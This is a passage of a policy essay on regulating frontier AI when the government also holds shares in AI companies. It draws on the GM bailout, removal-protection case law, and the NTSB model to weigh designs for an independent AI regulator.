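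These principles protected GM from political interference, but they did not cover the officials who regulated car safety. Those officials worked for the Transportation Department while the Treasury held the shares, so the owner and the regulator at least answered to different cabinet secretaries. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) raised the conflicts of interest created by a large public stake and suggested putting the car-company shares in an independent trust, but the Treasury kept the shares.

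GM's ignition-switch recall later provided a partial test of whether government ownership had softened regulation. The ignition switches in some GM cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reports that opponents of the bailout wanted Congress to find out whether the government's stake had influenced regulators.

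The earlier history suggests an explanation other than government ownership, despite the suspicious timing. GM has said it knew of a problem with certain switches as far back as 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*. The safety regulator considered a formal investigation of airbag failures in these cars in 2007, when the government owned no GM shares, and again in 2010, when the Treasury was the majority owner. It decided against one both times, and seems to have missed the link between the switches and the airbags. Ownership may still have influenced the 2010 decision, but the regulator had been no stricter before the government owned shares.

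### Rules for holding AI shares

Non-voting shares would stop ministers from running an AI company, but they would not reduce the public's loss if a regulator halted its main product. Preferred shares with a fixed dividend would reduce that loss in most cases, because a safety rule that merely cut the company's profits would not affect the payments. But the public would also give up most of the gains, which are the main reason politicians want AI shares.

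An arm's-length fund keeps the shares away from the regulator and its minister. To avoid repeating the weaknesses of the AIG trust, the law should give the regulator no part in choosing the trustees. It should also forbid the fund to lobby on safety rules, except through published comments. Equal stakes across companies would reduce favouritism, though the fund would still lose from any rule that hurt the whole industry.

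A sale date limits how long the conflict lasts. The Treasury sold about 7.7 billion Citigroup shares during 2010, many of them under a prearranged trading plan. If officials cannot change the date or size of a sale, they have less opportunity to delay bad news until afterwards. If a government sells a stake in ten equal instalments, a safety order that lowers the share price by a given amount costs it half as much after the fifth sale as before the first. But a sale date only makes sense for a rescue or a temporary investment, because a permanent fund that pays citizens a dividend is supposed to keep its shares.

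Publishing contacts would cost the least money of these rules. The government could list every meeting and call about a company between the people who manage the government's shares in it and the people who regulate it, with a short delay for security matters. This register would make regular pressure riskier and show journalists and courts where to look for it, though it would not stop a minister from hinting informally.

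### What *Trump v. Slaughter* left of removal protection

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, because keeping her did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for causes it listed, such as neglect of duty. The Court held that this restriction violated the Constitution and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

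Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must be removable at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the Court considered all of this executive. An agency that could stop the release of an AI model would almost certainly be using executive power too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses it, and although the Court did not rule on the commission's members, they have probably lost their protection from removal at will.

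The Court left a few exceptions open. On the same day, it ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls that ruling narrow. The Federal Reserve's special status depends on a history that no AI regulator could share. The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. It also recognised that bodies with only "investigative and informative" powers might not exercise executive power at all.

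Roberts also argued that an agency free of presidential control often becomes more obedient to Congress. The AEC's history supports this, since the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed for reactors at least as hard as the White House did. Protecting commissioners from removal by the president would not have helped the AEC much against a committee that shaped its laws and budget.

Separate funding has survived better than removal protection, at least in law. In 2024, the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement under which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. But the bureau's head has to request the money, and separate funding does little for a regulator whose head won't use it. In February 2025, the bureau's acting head, who was also Trump's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that it needed nothing for the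 next quarter.

Congress can still make an agency harder for the president to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. If each party held some of the seats, members of the president's party would need a vote from the other party.

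Such voting rules would help safety only if companies needed approval before acting. Suppose four of five commissioners must approve a new AI model, and the president dismisses the two from the other party. The remaining three cannot approve anything. But if companies can release models without approval and the commission needs four votes to halt one, the same dismissals leave it unable to do so.

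### Checks on a president who directs both agencies

Publishing test results makes them harder to ignore quietly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, is a useful model. A 1974 Act separated it from the Transportation Department, which regulates the airlines. The board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publishes them, and the Transportation Secretary must respond within 90 days. An AI testing body could work the same way, though it would withhold details that would help attackers.

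Members of such a body might also keep some legal protection from removal, since it would only investigate and inform. The Supreme Court has not settled this, and Trump dismissed a member of the transportation board in 2025. Congress could instead place the testers in the legislative branch. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, the decision leaves that option open. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot remove him. But an official who answers to Congress in this way cannot enforce laws, so these testers could warn about a model without being able to halt it.

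Courts are better at reviewing decisions than at reviewing inaction. In 1983, insurers challenged the Reagan administration's cancellation of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and the Supreme Court held that the administration had acted arbitrarily. Two years later, the Court held that judges should usually not review an agency's decision against taking enforcement action. A regulator that never investigates a favoured AI company would therefore be hard to sue. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the regulator to issue a written decision, with reasons, before each model release, and by specifying who may challenge it.

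Outside evaluators would provide evidence that a minister could not easily suppress. They have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them, because a harsh report could lose them the next contract. The regulator could assign evaluators at random from an approved list and pay them from a common fee on developers. But a president who controlled the regulator could influence who was on the list, so the law should let rejected evaluators appeal to a court.

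Reporting to the legislature works best when the minister cannot edit the report. The National Transportation Safety Board must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so legislators can see what the president cut. An AI regulator could likewise send its test results and staffing requests to the legislature and the minister simultaneously. This only helps if legislators pay attention, and the oversight hearings on offshore drilling show how quickly their interest can fade in years without an accident.

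### Applying the options to a regulator in the Commerce Department

The main frontier AI bills before Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes AI exports and manages the government's Intel shares. Moving the department's model testers and export licensing officials to a new commission would disrupt urgent work. It would also provide less independence than a similar move did in 1974, because the president could dismiss the new commissioners at will.

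Moving the promotional work instead would be easier. The Treasury or a separate fund could hold the Intel shares and any stakes Commerce completes in quantum companies, and the Export-Import Bank, which already finances American exports, could take over much of the AI exports program. The regulator would keep all its model testers. If Congress would not go that far, it could at least take the quantum investments away from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so that the institute's director would not be responsible for both those investments and the testing of frontier models.

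The regulator could be a bureau with the same kind of protection as the Comptroller of the Currency. The Commerce Secretary would appoint none of its leaders and could not delay its rules or intervene in a decision about a particular company. The president would nominate its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Fees on frontier developers would pay for its staff and tests, and the law would set the amounts so that the secretary could not reduce them. *Slaughter* should not prevent this, since the limits would apply to the secretary, not the president.

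The secretary's emergency power to halt a model under the SAFE AI Act draft needs separate treatment because a fast order may be necessary if a model is helping people attack hospitals. The law could make such an order expire after 30 days unless the bureau confirmed it with published evidence. It could also require the secretary to disclose any public stake in the company or its competitors. The secretary could still favour a company by not issuing an order, so the bureau should be able to issue one without asking the secretary.

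Congress also has to choose what happens if the bureau does nothing. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, an advanced model would need approval before release, so a president who left the bureau understaffed would delay the companies he wanted to help. If the law only let the government block dangerous models, understaffing the bureau would let those models through. Prior approval is therefore the better protection if the president favours the industry. However, it could also delay models that would do a lot of good, and a hostile president could use it to hold back a company he disliked, which Anthropic has particular reason to fear. A deadline that companies could enforce in court would limit that danger, provided that missing the deadline did not count as approval.
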